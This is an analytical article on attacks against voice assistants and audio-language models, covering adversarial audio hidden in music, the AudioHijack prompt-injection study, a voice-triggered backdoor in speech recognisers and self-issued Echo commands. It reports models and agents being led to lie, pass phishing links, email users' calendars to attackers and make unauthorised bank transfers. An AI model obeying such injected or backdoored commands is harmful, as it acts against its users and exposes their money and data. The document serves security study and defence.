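The change had to be much louder to work when played through a loudspeaker. It had less than 4% of the song's power in the file versions, but about two-thirds to three-quarters in the loudspeaker versions. The researchers played the songs to 204 people online. Between 15% and 28% noticed something abnormal in the file versions, depending on the type of music, compared with 65% on average for the loudspeaker versions. Many of them blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and nobody identified a word of any command.

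Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, did the same with DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner had fooled only with files. They simulated echoes recorded in many rooms and limited the change to pitches that ordinary equipment reproduces well. They then hid each of three phrases in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song by Owl City. All six combinations worked ten times out of ten, both through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and when broadcast to a portable FM radio.

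| Music | Hidden phrase | Power of the change, relative to the music | Listeners who noticed something abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | hello world | 12% | 36% |
| Bach | open the door | 30% | 56% |
| Bach | OK Google | 95% | 48% |
| Owl City | hello world | 7% | 32% |
| Owl City | open the door | 5% | 44% |
| Owl City | OK Google | 55% | 48% |

The perfect scores are partly a result of selection. The team tested 500 versions of each combination and, among those that never failed in 20 plays, reported the one with the quietest change. A version with a true success rate of 90% would pass all 20 plays about 12% of the time, so some of the reported clips may be less reliable than they look.

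Twenty-five people listened to each clip, and none of them heard the hidden phrase, even after learning that the clip contained a voice. When given a list of eight phrases, at most two of the 25 picked the right one. Those who noticed something described fuzzy music, a bad Skype connection or birds in the background. So a person at home might notice the poor sound without suspecting a command.

The command "open the door" needed about six times as much added power, relative to the music, in the cello piece as in the pop song. Yakura and Sakuma think this is because the singing already contains some of the speech sounds in the phrase. Resemblance to the command therefore still helps the attacker, though the attack doesn't require it.

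Both teams worked at short range. According to *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), another team later succeeded at up to six metres, even with no direct line between the loudspeaker and the microphone.

An attacker usually can't see the inner workings of a commercial recogniser, so it matters whether a recording made to fool one system also fools another. Yuan and colleagues took some of the songs they had altered to fool Kaldi and tried them on two products from iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech company. The commands "open the door" and "good night" worked every time on both products, while "airplane mode on" worked 66% of the time on one and never on the other. None of the songs they tried on DeepSpeech worked until the researchers altered them again for that system.

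Commands sent by ultrasound or laser exploit the microphone rather than the recogniser. Ultrasound is too high-pitched for people to hear, but imperfections in a microphone can convert part of it into the frequencies of ordinary speech. In the laser experiment that Bispham describes, the microphone of a Google Home responded to a beam of light as if it were sound. In both cases the recogniser receives a normal command and transcribes it correctly, so a more accurate recogniser wouldn't help, though a better microphone could. Yuan and colleagues say that the iPhone 6 Plus, for example, suppresses ultrasonic commands. They add that the attacker has to place special equipment close to the device.

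### Hijacking an audio-language model

DeepSpeech and the version of Kaldi used in these experiments are now old. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues adapted the idea to 13 audio-language models with an attack called AudioHijack.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to process a recording from someone else, such as by transcribing a meeting or identifying a song. The attacker has altered the recording but can't see or change the request. The alteration makes the model begin its answer with words the attacker chose, such as a statement that it will email the user's calendar to a certain address. After writing this, the model often acts as if the user had asked for it and calls the tools to do it.

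The main difficulty is that the model's answer depends on the request as well as the recording. On Voxtral-Mini, one of the 13 models, recordings tuned to a single request produced the intended behaviour in only 18% to 65% of trials with other requests. The researchers therefore tuned each recording on 100 requests and pushed the model to give more weight to the recording than to the user's request. They tested the recordings on 100 new requests, some typed and some spoken. The length of the request hardly affected the success rate, although the rate was slightly lower for long spoken requests.

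The first tests involved no tools, and their aims included making a model claim that it couldn't hear anything, refuse a harmless request, state a falsehood or pass on a phishing link. Averaged over the models, the recordings produced the intended behaviour in 84% to 94% of trials, depending on the aim, as judged by three other language models. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%. It represents all sound with only 1,000 symbols, which the researchers think left too little room for fine adjustments.

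Three of the models could use tools. On average, the recordings made them carry out an unauthorised web search, file download or email in 79% to 96% of trials. The hardest task was to read the user's calendar and then email it to the attacker. This worked in 95% of trials on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

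The altered part can also be a small fraction of a long recording. In 97% of trials, altering 15 seconds of a one-minute recording made the smallest model output a statement that it couldn't hear. The rate fell to 58% for a ten-minute recording, but rose to 89% when 30 seconds were altered.

The title calls the attack imperceptible, but the researchers did not test it on listeners. They shaped the change to resemble the echo of a room, then compared the altered audio with a copy of the original to which they had added ordinary echo. The difference was small, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 dB, but this measurement leaves out the echo itself, which a person who knew the original recording might notice. Futurism goes beyond this evidence when it describes the altered audio as completely undetectable to the human ear.

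To compute the change, the attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Many companies publish the weights of some of their models. The researchers attacked three commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral by submitting recordings that had already worked on these published models.

| Intended behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
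|---|---|---|---|
| Claim not to hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two services run close relatives of the models the researchers used to prepare the recordings. Voxtral Small is a harder test because it has a different language model, but it shares its audio component with Voxtral Mini. The results are therefore good evidence that attackers can use published weights against a commercial service built on the same model. They are only weak evidence about services whose models have nothing in common with a published one, and Chen and colleagues also say that transfer between different model families remains insufficient.

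The researchers also did not test phones or smart speakers. In their tests of commercial services, they sent the audio directly to the model, whereas Futurism imagines a background video on YouTube taking over a smart speaker in the same room. Microsoft replied that the study examined controlled, direct interactions with the model and that developers can add further protection to their applications.

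### How altered recordings differ from confusable phrases

Anyone can say a near-match such as "fresh parmesan", and a manufacturer can find some of these phrases by comparing phonemes. The words heard in an altered recording give almost no indication that it carries a command. Carlini and Wagner chose their target phrases at random, and every one worked. Checking every phrase that resembles "unlock the door" would not help a manufacturer detect that command in an altered recording of "what a lovely evening".

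The attacker, however, has to deliver that particular recording. Saying the same sentence aloud wouldn't work, because the command is in the change made to the audio, not the words. The change also depends on the system the attacker computed it for, which is why the Kaldi songs failed on DeepSpeech. Naturally confusable phrases can also depend on a certain voice or recording, but an attacker can find them by observing how a device responds, without knowing anything about its software.

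This supports the claim that a designer can't rule out any phrase beforehand, but not that every phrase works as an attack, since the unaltered recordings remained harmless. Even the first claim rests on samples. The most complete success, 1,000 out of 1,000, came from files submitted to a single recogniser in 2018.

### A recogniser that responds to one person's voice

An attacker who can alter the model can make the victim's own speech carry the command. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behavior only when its input contains a particular trigger. In most earlier audio backdoors, the attacker had to add the trigger to the sound. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a person's natural voice as the trigger, so the attacker needs no access to the sound once the model is in use.

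The attacker needs to train the model further before the victim uses it. The attacker could be, for example, a dishonest employee or someone who has broken into the company that supplies the model. The researchers first trained the models to distinguish between speakers, and then to give false transcripts for one speaker and accurate ones for everyone else. Their main target was the actress Judi Dench. They used two minutes of real recordings of her and 18 minutes of speech in a clone of her voice, and tested the models on real recordings from other sessions.

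In the simplest test, the model had to replace whatever Dench said with "I am hacked". Whisper-medium, a recogniser from OpenAI, did so for 90.2% of her clips and for 1.7% of other people's. A version of NVIDIA's Parakeet did so for 97.0% of hers and none of the others. When the trigger was the voice of one of four other actors instead, Whisper's rates were 50% to 68%, so the results for Dench are better than an attacker could generally expect.

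In a second test, the researchers trained two models to add an order for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript of anything Dench said, then passed the transcripts to AI agents with access to a simulated bank. Whisper-medium added the order to the transcripts of 93.2% of her clips and 1.7% of other people's. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio-language model, added it to 77.4% of hers and 3.3% of other people's.

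When a transcript contained the order, the agents didn't always carry it out. With Whisper's transcripts, Claude Haiku made the transfer in 47.9% of cases, GPT-4o in 57.3%, Claude Sonnet in 70.8% and Claude Opus in 82.3%. With Qwen's, the rates ranged from 48.9% for Haiku to 94.8% for GPT-4o. Multiplying these rates by the share of transcripts that contained the order gives a rough chance of 38% to 77% that any one clip of Dench speaking would lead to a transfer. The figures in the paper's abstract, 96.9% for adding the order and up to 87.5% for carrying it out, don't match its detailed results.

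A Russian news report by Antipov (2026) is titled *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»* ("You said 'hello', and the AI heard 'transfer $5,000'"). In this test, the recogniser kept the "hello" and added the command after it. The agent received both as the user's own message, and nothing in the text showed that the user hadn't said the second part. Someone would have to compare the transcript with the audio to discover this.

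Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper to reverse Dench's meaning by adding or removing a "not". This could turn "I didn't agree" into "I did agree", a change that would be harder to spot than an unexpected payment. The attack worked on only 35% of the clips where such a change was possible, and it made the recogniser less accurate for everybody. On one standard set of recordings, the word error rate rose from 6.7% to 19.7%, which an owner might well notice.

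In the payment test, nearly any phrase worked as an attack on the recogniser if Dench spoke it. Her words didn't have to resemble a command, and nobody had to alter her voice. As with the sound-alike skills, the attacker changed M(x) without changing the sound, this time for almost everything one person says. Because this result depends on the tampering, it doesn't show how often an untampered recogniser would mistake her speech for a command.

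The backdoor can also nearly disappear if the owner trains the model further. In tests with two of the other actors, additional training on clean recordings reduced Whisper's rate of false transcripts from 55% or more to at most 2.3%, even when the recordings didn't include the target's voice. Qwen's average rate fell only from 46.5% to 32.5% after training on one of the same sets of recordings.

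## How far the comparison with malware holds

A recogniser with a backdoor is close to ordinary malware, which is software that someone puts on a computer to do things its owner doesn't want. A video containing a spoken command puts no software on the device, but researchers often describe both in the same terms. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) call their recorded commands "payloads" and compare a radio station that broadcasts them to a command-and-control server, which an attacker uses to direct infected machines. The table sets out the comparison.

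| Part | Ordinary malware | A command carried by sound |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | An email attachment or a download | A video, an advertisement or a phone call |
| Flaw | A programming error, or a user who falls for a trick | A recognition error, or a device that accepts any voice |
| Payload | Code | A command |
| Privileges | Those of the program or account that runs the code | Whatever the assistant may do |
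| Spread | Some kinds copy themselves to other machines | The recording reaches whoever plays it |
| Persistence | Often survives a restart | Usually none once the action is over |
| Patching | The manufacturer corrects the faulty code | The manufacturer blocks a sound, closes a route or retrains a model |

### Carriers and flaws

The comparison with malware fits the Windows Vista flaw of 2007 well because a website could exploit it. Willison (2007), in *1st February 2007*, quotes a tester who made a sound file that activated Vista's speech recognition, opened the file browser, deleted the documents folder and emptied the trash. A web page could play such a file to any visitor, according to INCIBE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2007-0675* (2007), which rates the flaw 7.6 out of 10, or "high".

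Microsoft (2007) saw little reason to worry, because the attack required the owner to have set up speech recognition and left the loudspeakers and microphone on. Anyone sitting at the computer would also hear the commands and see their effects. These conditions made the attack unlikely to succeed against a randomly chosen visitor, but they would not have protected someone who relied on voice control and had left the room.

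Ten years later, Burger King used a television advertisement as the carrier. *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes an employee saying that 15 seconds isn't enough to explain what is in a Whopper, then asking, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*, phones and smart speakers around the country responded by listing the ingredients. The article describes the advertisement as probably the first made to trigger such devices. The answer came from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, so Burger King controlled the question but not the reply.

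Neither case involved a recognition error, so both sounds fall outside the exploitable set. Viewers heard the same request that their devices picked up, and the flaw was that the devices accepted commands from a loudspeaker. An advertisement containing a misheard phrase would be a better carrier, because people would have no reason to connect it with what their device did next. AudioHijack resembles an infected email attachment even more closely, since the user gives the altered recording to the model.

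The comparison is weaker for the payload. Code can make a computer do anything its permissions allow, including things no designer thought of, while a command to a conventional assistant can only select from functions the assistant already has. An attacker can combine several of these functions, as the Vista tester did, but can't add a new one by sound alone.

### Borrowed privileges

Malware usually runs with the permissions of the program or user account it has taken over. A spoken command similarly runs with the assistant's permissions. In *Your Voice Assistant is Mine* (2014), Diao, Liu and colleagues used this to give an Android app powers its user had never granted.

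Their app requested no permissions. Android let any app play sound and open Google Voice Search, the phone's built-in assistant. The app opened the assistant and played it a recorded command, such as a request to call a number. The assistant was allowed to make calls, so the phone made the call. The app could also use the assistant to send texts and emails, or to ask for the owner's location and next appointment. If a call was already in progress, the person at the other end could hear the assistant's answers.

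In tests on three phone models, nearly all the app's commands worked in a quiet room. Five antivirus programs failed to flag the app. Most of the commands worked only on phones without a password or pattern lock, but a bug in Google's app allowed calls even from a locked phone.

To avoid being overheard, the app used the phone's sensors and clock to look for times, such as 3 a.m., when the phone was lying still in the dark. It then played the commands at the lowest volume the phone could recognise. At one metre, they reached 54 to 56 decibels, close to the 55 decibels at which, according to the researchers, noise tends to wake people. At half a metre, where a phone on a bedside table might be, they reached 57 or 58 decibels, so the attack could have woken some of its victims.

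This app was malware in the ordinary sense, because the victim had to install it. Sound only extended what it could do. The other cases need no installed software, but their effects also depend on what the voice system is allowed to do. Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that voice commands could not, by default, approve the prompt that Vista displayed before an administrative change. That restriction protected the system's settings but not the owner's documents. Esposito and colleagues cite a 2014 attack by Jang and others that overcame it, in which a program with few privileges used Windows Speech Recognition to gain administrator rights.

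### What remains after the sound stops

Once an assistant has carried out an attacker's command, such as turning on a light, the attacker has no further control over the assistant. But ordinary malware can keep running for months and receive new instructions. The damage from a single command may still last, for example if it deletes a folder.

Esposito and colleagues tried to control an Amazon Echo Dot for longer by playing recorded commands through its own loudspeaker, where its microphone would pick them up. The sound could come from a phone or laptop connected by Bluetooth, or from an internet radio station that a malicious skill had opened. The researchers measured success rates only for Bluetooth.

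An Echo normally lowers its volume after it detects the wake word, so it often missed the rest of a longer command. The researchers found another flaw that kept the volume up, which doubled the recognition rate on average. With its help, they got these results:

| Action | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Control the lights | 14 of 15 |
| Call a chosen phone number | 11 of 15 |
| Change a linked calendar | 8 of 9 |
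| Buy something on Amazon | 5 of 5, once the wrong item |

When the Echo asked for confirmation, a recorded "yes" a few seconds later was enough. The paper also reports a 99% success rate for an Echo closely surrounded by objects, which reflect the sound back to the microphone. In other positions, the rate averaged above 50%.

The researchers then tested the attack in three homes, using their own Echo in place of the residents' device. Connecting to it by Bluetooth took about 25 seconds, and nobody noticed. After that, they could reconnect without repeating the set-up, even from outside the building. In two of the homes, they gave commands from eight metres away through two walls.

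They could also open a skill that impersonated Alexa. It stayed open by inserting more than an hour of silence into its replies, and another command could restart that hour. The skill captured all 41 commands the residents gave while it was running. Everyone noticed slow or wrong answers but blamed a bug. One person restarted the device after seeing its light blink.

Restarting the Echo stops the sound and disconnects the attacker, so the attack is less persistent than malware that restarts with the computer. But it can still last a long time, since only about a quarter of the 18 Echo owners the researchers surveyed had ever restarted theirs.

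The commands were in plain synthetic speech. Everyone in the same room heard them, but nobody beyond the adjacent rooms did. The researchers also tried hiding commands in songs, which would have been less conspicuous but proved far less reliable. At the best settings, only 2% of these clips made the Echo carry out a complete command from its own loudspeaker, and the songs that had worked best did so again only about 15% of the time.

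A spoken command can also lead to the installation of real malware. In *Voice Hacking*, Payne, Mazuran and Abegaz (2018) used one to open a malicious web page on an outdated Android phone. The page gave them control of the phone, through which they then attacked Windows computers on the same Wi-Fi network. The command only opened the page, as tapping a link would have done, and from then on the attack worked like ordinary malware.

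### Patches that block one route

Microsoft patched the Vista flaw on 10 June 2008, about 16 months after its disclosure on 30 January 2007 (Tenable, *MS08-032*, 2008). The title of Microsoft's bulletin (2008) describes the update as a set of "kill bits", settings that stop Internet Explorer from loading particular components. Such a fix can stop a web page from using the speech software, but it doesn't help Windows distinguish its owner's voice from a loudspeaker, which may be why Jang and colleagues could still attack Windows by voice in 2014.

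According to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017), Google apparently registered the advertisement's sound clip on the day of the broadcast so that devices would ignore it, as it already did for its own commercials. Devices still answered a person who asked the same question.

Much of an assistant runs on the manufacturer's servers, so one change there can protect every device at once. With ordinary malware, owners often have to install the patch themselves. A patch for the Windows flaw that Payne and colleagues used was available from March 2017, but WannaCry still spread through that flaw later that year. Google's fix was quick but narrow. If it matched only that recording, a different actor asking the same question could have got past it.

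Amazon gave a medium severity rating to the flaws that Esposito and colleagues reported. In *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands*, Esposito (2023) says that Amazon acknowledged three vulnerabilities and "(partially)" fixed them. Self-issued commands have an identifiable cause, and a device could in principle ignore a wake word in the audio it is playing. Misheard phrases have no single cause to remove, and Bispham's retest of Google Assistant suggests that an update can introduce new mishearings.

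### Reaching many devices at once

The number of devices a recording reaches depends on its audience. In Georgetown University's *Hidden Voice Commands Could Attack Your Smartphone, Study Shows*, Micah Sherr, who co-wrote *Hidden Voice Commands*, imagines a popular kitten video with a command in the background. A million people watch it, 10,000 of them have their phones nearby, and 5,000 of those phones open a web page containing malware.

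Sherr calls this a "possible scenario", and the figures are assumptions. He assumes that 1% of viewers have a phone within range and that half of those phones respond. The second assumption isn't far from his team's laboratory results, which imply that the distorted "OK Google" and "turn on airplane mode" would both work about 43% of the time if the two successes are independent. But those results come from a controlled test, which didn't measure how many viewers keep a suitable phone near the loudspeaker. The malware on the web page would also have to work on each phone.

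If all the assumptions held, twice as many viewers would mean twice as many affected phones, but those phones would not pass the command on to others. The radio station in Esposito and colleagues' attack has the same limit. It could send commands to many Echos at once, but only to those whose owners had opened the malicious skill.

### When a sound could spread by itself

Self-spreading malware passes from each infected machine to others. A sound could spread this way only if its command made the device play the sound again.

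Suppose that k other devices can hear a triggered device and have not yet responded. Each of them responds and repeats the sound with probability q. One device then triggers kq others on average, those trigger (kq)² more, and so on. The number can keep growing only if kq is greater than 1. If it is less than 1, the expected total, including the first device, is

1 + kq + (kq)² + … = 1 / (1 − kq)

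In an invented example, every smart speaker in a block of flats is within earshot of two others. Each speaker wakes to the sound 90% of the time and then recognises the command 80% of the time. In half of those cases, it plays the sound back clearly enough for the next speaker. So q is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36, and kq is 0.72. Each speaker the attacker triggers would lead to a total of about 3.6 triggered speakers, and then the spread would stop. With three others within earshot, kq would be 1.08, just enough for growth.

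Even these assumptions are generous, because walls block sound and the devices in neighbouring flats may come from a different manufacturer and need a different recording. The value of k also falls as the sound spreads, because nearby devices have already responded. In an office with ten phones on a table, kq might be well above 1 for a few seconds, but the spread would end once all ten had responded, unless someone carried a phone elsewhere and it played the sound again. By then, several people would probably have noticed the phones repeating the same sound.

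Malware that spreads over a network has a large advantage here. If an infected computer can reach a million others, a success rate of one in 100,000 makes kq equal to 10. Payne and colleagues cite an estimate that WannaCry may have compromised as many as 400,000 computers in 150 countries.

The Google Home and Echo that kept prompting each other never triggered a third device. Esposito and colleagues also describe a 2017 attack by Alepis and Patsakis in which a phone controlled by an attacker's server spoke commands to itself and to nearby devices. Those devices did not pass the commands on. Neither case meets the condition for self-sustaining spread, and none of the other attacks that Esposito and colleagues review is a chain in which each victim's device triggers new ones.

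### Infected computers that exchange data by sound

In 2013, researchers demonstrated that laptops could exchange data through their loudspeakers and microphones. Every laptop had to have the necessary software already, so these experiments are not evidence that sound spreads malware.

In *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air*, Hanspach and Goetz (2014) adapted a system for underwater communication to frequencies that people can barely hear or can't hear at all. Two laptops exchanged data at about 20 bits per second over 8.2 metres using ultrasound, and over 19.7 metres at slightly lower frequencies. Five laptops could also relay messages to one another. Each message held up to eleven characters and took about six seconds per hop, which would be enough to leak a typed password.

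Some secure facilities ban microphones to stop malware from passing data between computers by sound. *MOSQUITO* (2018) showed that malware could get around such a ban by turning a connected loudspeaker or headphones into a microphone. Loudspeakers exchanged 10 to 166 bits per second at distances of up to eight metres, and headphones worked at up to three metres.

In these experiments, sound carries data between computers in place of a network cable. The receiving program decodes the signal as intended, so there is no misrecognition. The attacker must find another way to install that program on each computer, whereas an attack that relies on a misheard command needs none of the attacker's software on the victim's device.

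### Use outside the laboratory

Of these cases, the Burger King advertisement is the clearest example of someone deliberately triggering strangers' devices. Its legal status was unclear. Roberts (2017) called it outrageous but not illegal in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*. Bispham quotes the privacy activist Lauren Weinstein, who pointed out that US law broadly prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and that neither the devices' owners nor Google had given Burger King permission.

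Evidence of criminal use is much scarcer. Tenable's record of the Vista flaw lists no known exploits. That may refer only to published attacks, because a tester quoted by Willison had a working sound file. Esposito and colleagues cite a 2021 study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills, which found that developers were not systematically using sound-alike names to attack users. Neither source confirms a criminal attack by misheard speech, but they cover only particular flaws and can't rule out that one had happened by late 2026.

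Such a crime could also be hard to identify. Bispham notes that attacks by sound are difficult to trace to their source, especially if the victim didn't hear them. Ordinary malware may leave a file for an investigator to examine, but a misheard command might leave only a log entry that looks like a normal request from the device's owner.

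## How wider use of voice enlarges the set of exploitable sounds

When a household connects its front-door lock to a voice assistant, the set of exploitable sounds grows even though the assistant's speech recognition hasn't changed. A sound that the assistant wrongly transcribed as "unlock the door" would previously have produced only an error message, because no lock was connected, but now it could open the door.

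If the household instead buys three more speakers, the same sounds remain exploitable, but more microphones can pick them up. This increases exposure, which depends on how many devices are listening, how long they listen and how much harm their actions can do. The set of exploitable sounds and the exposure often grow together. Adding a voice-controlled lock, for example, enlarges the set and also increases the possible harm, since unlocking a door is worse than playing the wrong song. But exposure can also grow while the set shrinks, as when a manufacturer makes its recogniser more accurate and sells more devices.

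### What adds sounds to the set

Every new command with real consequences brings its own near-matches. Bispham's tests imply that several hundred nonsense versions of one three-word command worked on the Google Assistant of 2018 and 2019, at least as audio files. If ten new commands each had as many, the set would gain several thousand sounds, not counting other voices, misheard remarks or altered recordings. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a machine gives each sound only one meaning at a time, so a new command enlarges the set only by the sounds that previously did nothing of consequence. If a sound that used to open the garage now opens the front door instead, the set stays the same size.

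Connected services add commands too. Amazon (2025) claims that Alexa+, the version of its assistant built on large language models, can work with tens of thousands of services and devices. The number of commands grows more slowly than the number of connections, since different brands of light bulb respond to the same words.

New languages matter most to an attacker who broadcasts a sound to many homes, because the set of exploitable sounds then includes any that work on a device in the audience. By July 2026, Amazon offered Alexa+ to everyone in the United States and Canada, and through early access in eight other countries. Japan followed on October 29, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). Apple's new Siri started in English only, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish due from October, as Engadget's *If you don't like using Siri, this iOS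 27 feature may change* reports. Each language has its own near-matches, and testing English commands won't find those in other languages.

Conversation modes also enlarge the set of exploitable sounds by removing the need for a wake word. In 2021 Amazon introduced one as an optional feature on two of its Echo Show displays. With Alexa+, users can say "Alexa" once and keep talking for as long as a blue light shows on the device, according to Amazon's guide to the assistant. In April 2026 Google added a similar mode to Gemini for Home, its replacement for Google Assistant on smart speakers. If the owner has enabled the mode, the microphone stays on for a few seconds after each request, according to Android Authority's *Google finally fixes one of the biggest reasons to resist upgrading* (2026).

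During those seconds, the device only has to recognize a sound as a request. Only one of Bispham's 15 nonsense wake phrases worked through the air, but an attacker who could wait for the owner to wake the device would need only the command. The sound would be in the exploitable set for a few seconds at a time, so M(x) depends on what the device was doing a moment earlier as well as on its software.

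A conversation mode also helps an attacker who wants to give several commands in a row. Suppose a recorded wake phrase works half the time and each command works 80% of the time once the device is awake. If each of three commands needs its own wake phrase, all three succeed in about 6% of attempts. If the device needs waking only once, they succeed in about 26%.

### How many false activations to expect

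A simple formula shows how exposure grows:

expected false activations per day = N × h × r

Here N is the number of devices, h is the hours of speech each device picks up per day, and r is the number of false activations per hour of speech. Amazon reports over 600 million Alexa devices. Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* describes this as the number sold, so some are probably no longer in use. The calculation below assumes that half are in use and that each picks up two hours of speech a day.

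Amazon doesn't give an error rate to go with its device count, so r has to come from Schönherr and colleagues' measurements of 2020.

| Recordings used to estimate r | False activations per hour | False activations per day on 300 million devices |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner parties | 0.04 | 25 million |
| All 13 days of audio, mostly television, news and recorded speech | 0.32 | 192 million |

The lower estimate rests on a single activation of "Alexa" in 24 hours of dinner parties, so the true rate for such recordings could easily be several times higher or much lower. Amazon has also replaced the software since. The check on the server would cut about half of these activations short, leaving millions of longer ones a day. These are rough estimates, but they show why a mistake that a household notices once a week can happen constantly across a whole product line. If the number of devices doubles,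 r has to halve to keep the total the same.

Conversation modes add a term to the formula. If a device leaves its microphone on k times a day, and each time has a probability q of taking other talk in the room for a request, then

expected false activations per day = N × (h × r + k × q)

At the dinner-party rate, a device that hears two hours of speech a day would wake by mistake about once every 12 days. If its owner also made ten requests a day, a q of just 1 in 120 would double the rate of mistaken wakes. Amazon and Google don't give a value for q, but it could well be that high, since people often turn back to each other after speaking to a device. Amazon (2026) reports that customers talk to the new Alexa two to three times more than before, which would raise k, and with it the extra term, even if nobody bought another speaker.

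### What a false activation can cost

Let p be the chance that a false activation ends in a particular action, and c the cost of that action. The expected harm is then the number of false activations multiplied by the sum of p × c over all the actions the assistant can take. The figures in this table are invented:

| Unwanted action | Times per million false activations | Cost each time | Total cost |
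|---|---|---|---|
| Plays music | 1,000 | $0.10 | $100 |
| Buys something | 10 | $30 | $300 |
| Sends a private message | 10 | $50 | $500 |
| Unlocks a door | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

An assistant that can only play music causes $100 of harm per million false activations. One with all four powers causes $2,900, or 29 times as much, even though it activates by mistake just as often. Opening the door accounts for more than two-thirds of that total, although it happens only once per million false activations.

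This average describes accidents, but an attacker would choose a sound that unlocks doors. If a clip that worked on one in 1,000 devices were played to 10,000 devices with connected locks, it would unlock ten doors, at a cost of $20,000 on the same assumptions.

The harm also depends on who owns the device. Bispham points out that voice control is especially useful to elderly and disabled people, who may rely on an assistant that others use for convenience. An attack that turns off the heating could be dangerous, rather than just a nuisance, for someone who can't walk to the thermostat.

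### What voice systems could do by late 2026

In 2018, 8% of adults in the UK owned a smart speaker, according to a British government survey that Bispham cites. Voice systems have since spread to many more kinds of device, and they can now do far more.

| System | Examples of what it can do | How it starts listening |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ on Echo devices | Control connected devices, order food, buy goods, arrange a repair | Wake word, then none for follow-ups |
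| Alexa+ on Fire TV | Control connected devices, show a camera feed | Usually a button on the remote; some models are hands-free |
| Gemini for Home | Control lights and play media | Wake phrase, then optionally none for follow-ups |
| Siri AI | Search messages, send photos, move meetings, act in other apps | "Hey Siri", a button or a swipe |
| Chatbot voice modes | Converse and, in some products, use tools | The user opens a session |
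| Telephone agents | Talk to callers and, in some products, use tools | The call connects |
| Meeting assistants | Transcribe and summarise | Someone starts a recording |

Alexa+ has gained the widest powers over the home and money. The Echo Dot that Amazon released in October 2026 can connect directly to lights, locks and thermostats. Amazon also says Alexa+ can find a repair service online for a broken oven, sign in and arrange the visit without supervision. In April, Amazon's chief executive said Alexa+ customers made three times as many purchases on their devices and used smart-home functions 50% more, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Unveils Line of Tablets Powered by Alexa+* (2026).

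The number of people who speak to Alexa+ is harder to establish. Amazon once put the number of Alexa+ customers in the tens of millions, and by October 2026 claimed that hundreds of millions were using "the new Alexa experiences". The later figure may include people using Alexa for Shopping, which is available on Amazon's website and app without an Echo. Alexa for Shopping builds on Rufus, a shopping assistant that Amazon says helped over 300 million people in 2025. Much of the increase could therefore come from people typing questions about products, which doesn't expose them to attacks through sound.

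Amazon has also been adding Alexa+ automatically to compatible Fire TV devices in the United States. According to WOWO's *Your Fire TV May Have a New AI Assistant*, most Fire TV Stick users have to hold down a button on the remote while they speak. Dialogue in a film can't activate the assistant without that button press, so these devices add much less exposure than the same number of smart speakers. Other Fire TV devices, such as the Fire TV Cube, have microphones that can listen all the time.

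Google is replacing its assistant more gradually. Gemini for Home was still in early access in April 2026, according to BGR's *Google's Latest Smart Home Upgrade Is A Big Deal (And It's Free)*, so the old Google Assistant remained in many homes. While both are in use, an attacker who broadcasts a sound can exploit the weaknesses of either.

Apple's Siri AI, released with iOS 27 in September 2026, has more access to personal information. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos and take actions in other apps, and it runs on phones, tablets, computers, watches and the Vision Pro headset, according to Apple (2026). MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* lists "What's the door code Sarah texted me?" as a question the assistant can answer. If a phone read that code aloud to the wrong person, that person could get into the house even if the phone had no connection to the lock.

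Siri AI also works through AirPods and in cars with CarPlay, according to MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026). In a car, the radio and the microphone are in the same small space, so a broadcast sound would take a short and fairly predictable path to the microphone. Earphones may offer some protection, because a sound playing inside the wearer's ear is less likely to reach a microphone.

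Chatbots, telephone agents and meeting assistants don't usually need a wake word, because they are meant to listen to everything during a session. Anything said during the session can affect what the system does next, even though these systems don't add false activations in the ordinary sense.

### From listed commands to free-form requests

The original Siri could respond only to requests Apple had programmed it to handle. Amazon says in *Conversations with Alexa+* that users can speak to Alexa+ without memorising a list of commands, and claims that the assistant understands even half-formed thoughts. A manufacturer that searched only for near-matches to its listed commands would therefore miss remarks such as "it's dark in here".

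The list of possible actions also becomes open-ended. Bispham's larger mock bank had five actions, which a tester could check one at a time. An agent that has 20 tools and can make three tool calls in a row has 8,000 possible sequences, before counting different recipients or amounts. Most would be pointless, but the designer can't check them all to find the few that would be harmful.

This weakens one of the differences between spoken commands and malware. A spoken sentence still can't give an agent a new tool, but it can make the agent combine its tools in a way nobody planned, much as a short program combines a computer's basic operations. Siri AI and Alexa+ both accept several tasks in one request, so an attacker might need to get only one sentence past the owner.

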